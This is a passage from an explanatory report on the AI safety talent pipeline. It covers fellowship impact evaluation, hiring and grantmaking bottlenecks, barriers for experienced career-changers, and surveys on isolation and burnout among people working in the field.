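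The ML4Good staff member raised the harder problem that a study of people near the cutoff would never include the best three participants. The staff member said the courses are mainly for these three, and guessed that they often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the least difference to them. She may be right that they would enter the field anyway, but a good mentor could still change what an exceptional researcher works on, or lead them to found an organisation. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The proposed design is therefore useful for deciding whether to admit ten more people, but much less useful for deciding whether a programme should exist.

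Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round, which would avoid many of these problems. Kidd resisted because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he feared that they would leave if MATS assigned them people they did not want. He also expected AGI within a few years, so he was reluctant to weaken a cohort for results that would take 6 to 18 months. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores for this, and could ask for consent on future application forms.

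Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would have hired without the programme. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate, the programme has changed who works in the field without adding to it. Thomas-Walters found almost no evidence on this. She suggested asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they hired. A reader pointed out that fellowships also save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. She agreed that this benefit was real and measurable.

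ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an assessment of its own impact the day before its staff joined the discussion, and said the audit had encouraged it to do so. It had previously shown the assessment only to a funder. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a response rate, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would try to include one for its next cohort.

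## What later interviews and surveys show about jobs, isolation and strain

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research to learn what employers wanted. He focused on technical work and held fewer interviews about governance. Like Ivanov, he reported impressions and gave few counts.

### Too few people to supervise

Teichman's interviewees described the mentor shortage from the employer's side. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation may be unable to take on more people even when it has the money. It then hires only those who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems. Juniors who might reach that level with guidance do not get that guidance. If most employers do this, the field will also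 train few new supervisors, and the shortage will last.

Employers who would be seriously harmed by a bad hire want strong evidence about each candidate. They gave most weight to having worked with the person or to a trusted colleague's praise, and less to credentials, interviews and publications. Fellowships matter so much for getting a job partly because a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can vouch for them. MATS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some employers also told Teichman that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

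Newcomers also struggle to find jobs for reasons other than a lack of supervisors. Some large organisations had room for more staff but could not get internal approval to hire them. AI companies also give many of the jobs applying safety methods to products to their own engineers, because the work takes years of industry experience and outsiders cannot practise it.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek notes that research managers are especially hard to find, and that a good one need not be a great researcher. Some people who would struggle to get a research job could therefore work as research managers and help ease the shortage that keeps others out.

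Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies were already moving towards agents that write whole features. Senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code from these agents, but junior engineers often accepted it, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The tools therefore made good judgement more valuable and routine coding less so.

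The employers expected a similar change in research. In late 2025 they mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. This would be bad for newcomers, who usually develop judgement by doing the routine work first. But this is only a forecast, and a reader who asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

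### Experienced people who cannot get in

A set of 25 interviews published in 2026 suggests that many experienced professionals struggle to enter AI safety, although they ought to do well if employers want staff who need little supervision. The interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field, and to seven leaders of organisations and specialists in recruitment or training. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, health care and technology. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted.

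One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reviewers spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, yet posts across the field stayed open for months. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total.

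The interviewers assumed, for illustration, that one application takes four hours. At that rate, 670 applicants for one post would spend 2,680 hours applying, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work. The real total may be lower, since recruiters reported getting more applications written by AI.

Applicants rarely learned why they had been rejected, so they could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. One applicant held back criticism of a hiring process because the organisation running it also acted as a reference.

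Employers also looked for things that outsiders did not know how to demonstrate. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary, so a candidate could share the values and still fail. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from other fields, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. One candidate had about 15 years' experience in digital products, but organisations could not think of a use for it. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what to build.

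A reader with more than 20 years in public health had a similar experience. Several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although her work had often required decisions under great uncertainty.

Among the newcomers Ivanov interviewed, those from unusual backgrounds had the most trouble making sense of the field. According to the 2026 interviews, employers also often cannot make sense of such applicants. Employers most value experience in AI safety itself, which a career elsewhere does not provide.

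Employers have some reason for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This supports testing people on real tasks, but also suggests that employers who rely on CVs lose good candidates. Żurek had heard that organisations filling senior operations posts mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who do not share the mission.

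The interviewers found most of the 18 professionals through responses to their own earlier article, and did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Their interviews therefore cannot show how often experienced people fail to get in. Seven of the professionals had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable, and five had started their own projects.

### Getting a first grant

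Żurek puts the number of people making AI safety grants worldwide at 30 to 60, a figure from Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Hazell had just left the AI governance team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. He called the figure a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, and got 70 to 90 when he included related roles.

AI safety has much more funding now than in the lean months after FTX collapsed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to the field in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Staff at Coefficient and other large funders say they could give more if they had more people to assess proposals.

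This shortage is probably worst for people asking for small sums. If 30 to 60 grantmakers share $1 billion a year, each must direct about $17 million to $33 million, or roughly $70,000 to $145,000 a day over 230 working days. A newcomer who wants $50,000 to live on while doing research is asking for less than an average day's grants, but assessing an unknown person may take much longer than a day.

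Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding turned down, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence about the applicant than it seems. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* reports that evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months, which is hard on anyone without savings. Applicants must also identify what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and show they can carry it out. Newcomers are badly placed to identify what the field needs. Grantmakers sometimes start with their own idea and look for somebody to run it, but they tend to search among people they already know.

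Dependence on one funder makes this worse. Żurek thinks that Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and that constraints on the foundation stop it from funding whole groups of projects. A newcomer whose idea falls into one of those groups has few other funders to apply to.

First grants do exist. According to 80,000 Hours, many AI safety grants help individuals develop their career plans. Three of the 2026 interviewees had won career-transition grants or paid fellowships, although one who had made the move successfully found the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

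Hiring more grantmakers is hard for the same reason as finding more mentors. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled asking why charities did not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell had told him that the job needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years' experience. Yet Hazell's job at Coefficient was his first full-time post in AI safety after graduate school. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek thought it was usually better to hire a committed young person and let them learn over time.

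### Isolation inside and outside the hubs

Ivanov linked isolation to living outside the US and UK on the basis of at most seven people. A later survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand gives more detail. Seventeen of them worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. The organiser based the survey questions on 35 long interviews.

Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 14 had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a career in AI safety, and another 12 sometimes had. Respondents also rated how much various barriers had limited them, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A lack of well-paid local jobs averaged 3.11, a lack of mentorship 3.03 and a lack of local networks 2.33. People in technical work rated the lack of mentorship highest, while those in governance rated the lack of jobs highest.

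The survey had no comparison group in the US or UK, so it cannot show that distance from the main centres caused the loneliness. Distance does create practical obstacles. A reader of Żurek's post complained that most fellowships and jobs were in the US and Europe, and that the few open to applicants anywhere were for technical people. Some employers require several days of in-person work tests, so candidates elsewhere have to arrange travel, visas and time off.

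There is little evidence on how much local groups help. One commenter on the Australian and New Zealand survey had spent about three years in places with little or no effective altruism community. A monthly video call with the same few people had helped most, though the commenter found online contact much weaker than meeting in person. The organiser was looking into shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, partly to give people company.

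A 2026 account of a summer residency at Constellation complicates the geographical explanation. Constellation is a workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area for people from many of the main AI safety organisations. People there could discuss AI safety over lunch, go home to housemates who worked on AI and meet the same crowd at an evening event. Some still felt isolated, and others could not stop thinking about work. One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career.

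Colleagues can provide the like-minded company that some of Ivanov's interviewees lacked, but they cannot replace old friends, and constant talk about AI may make rest harder. The author had also heard residents complain that senior people gave unclear instructions and failed to follow through, so even a newcomer who finds a supervisor may get poor guidance. These are one person's observations of one intense summer. The author was unsure how common the problems were and planned to interview people in AI safety and, where possible, their families, friends and former colleagues.

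### Stress and burnout

Clearer Thinking, an organisation founded by Spencer Greenberg, ran an anonymous survey about the psychological difficulties of working on important problems. It invited people who worked, or had previously worked, on AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health or other causes. Greenberg discussed the results on an 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

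The typical respondent reported six difficulties, and 52% said these harmed their effectiveness at least moderately. Burnout affected 59%, guilt 56% and anxiety or worry 54%. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

The invitation, like Ivanov's, asked about difficulties, so self-selection is a worry here too. The published percentages do not separate AI safety from other causes, or newcomers from established staff. They show that strain was common among those who answered, but not how many newcomers to AI safety suffer from it.

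Hazell nevertheless argued that the field had a serious problem. He assumed that people in AI safety resembled the whole sample, or were worse off, but had not checked. He asked an AI model to estimate how much of its output the field was losing as a result, and got 6% to 7%, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. He only skimmed the model's reasoning, and guessed that the true loss was higher. On that basis he thought the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars to reduce the loss by one percentage point. The figure is too rough to guide a budget, but he had a reasonable point that funders who spend heavily to recruit people should also care whether those people can keep working.

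One reader questioned whether the danger of AI was the main cause. Using figures that a chatbot had helped to find, the reader compared the survey with studies of early-career academics:

| Difficulty | Clearer Thinking respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students in an Australian study often had impostor thoughts |
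| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. But the academics' answers are evidence against the idea that such distress is limited to people who work on catastrophic risks. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could cause much of it. Another reader objected that academia is known for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. The first reader answered that many people in AI safety also move between short fellowships and grants. Of 18 MATS alumni followed up five months after an extension of the programme, about three were unemployed.

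According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Newcomers who can't find work may also miss out on that relief.

Later in 2023, Ivanov described a similar mixture of causes when writing about his work as a therapist. He illustrated six patterns, each with a character. Some concerned AI directly, such as the feeling that nothing else matters or that the future is out of one's control. Others concerned life in the field. Chang lives far from the main centres and has nobody to talk to in person. Dmitry neglects everything else for AI safety and burns out. Ezra doubts that he is good enough, applies to several organisations, is rejected by all of them and takes a job outside the field to pay his bills.

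Ezra's story shows how hard it is to tell impostor syndrome from an accurate view of the competition. Ivanov returned to him in *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, where Ezra is a policy graduate who has won a fellowship, works 80 hours a week and is afraid to ask his supervisor questions. Ivanov advised people like him to judge themselves by skills they can improve, since they cannot control what others think. This advice may help people who already have a position, but it does not create more positions.

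Ivanov's clients had sought therapy, so their cases cannot show how common these problems are. He told a reader that the patterns were not unique to AI safety, though he saw them much more often in clients from the field. In the comments on his six patterns, one newcomer called the community much less supportive than other technical fields they had worked in. Several people Ivanov interviewed for his original post had said the opposite.

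People who want help may struggle to find a therapist who understands the subject. Another of Ivanov's characters, Bella, grows more anxious because her therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that people may need support that does not require an hour of explanation first, though its author knew of no study of the question. Some therapists and coaches are familiar with effective altruism, and one directory lists 80 providers. But in nearly five years of work, one coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from that community outside its conferences. An organiser at Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-support programmes, thought many people who could benefit from the programmes never heard of them because they did not use the forums and chat groups where it advertised.
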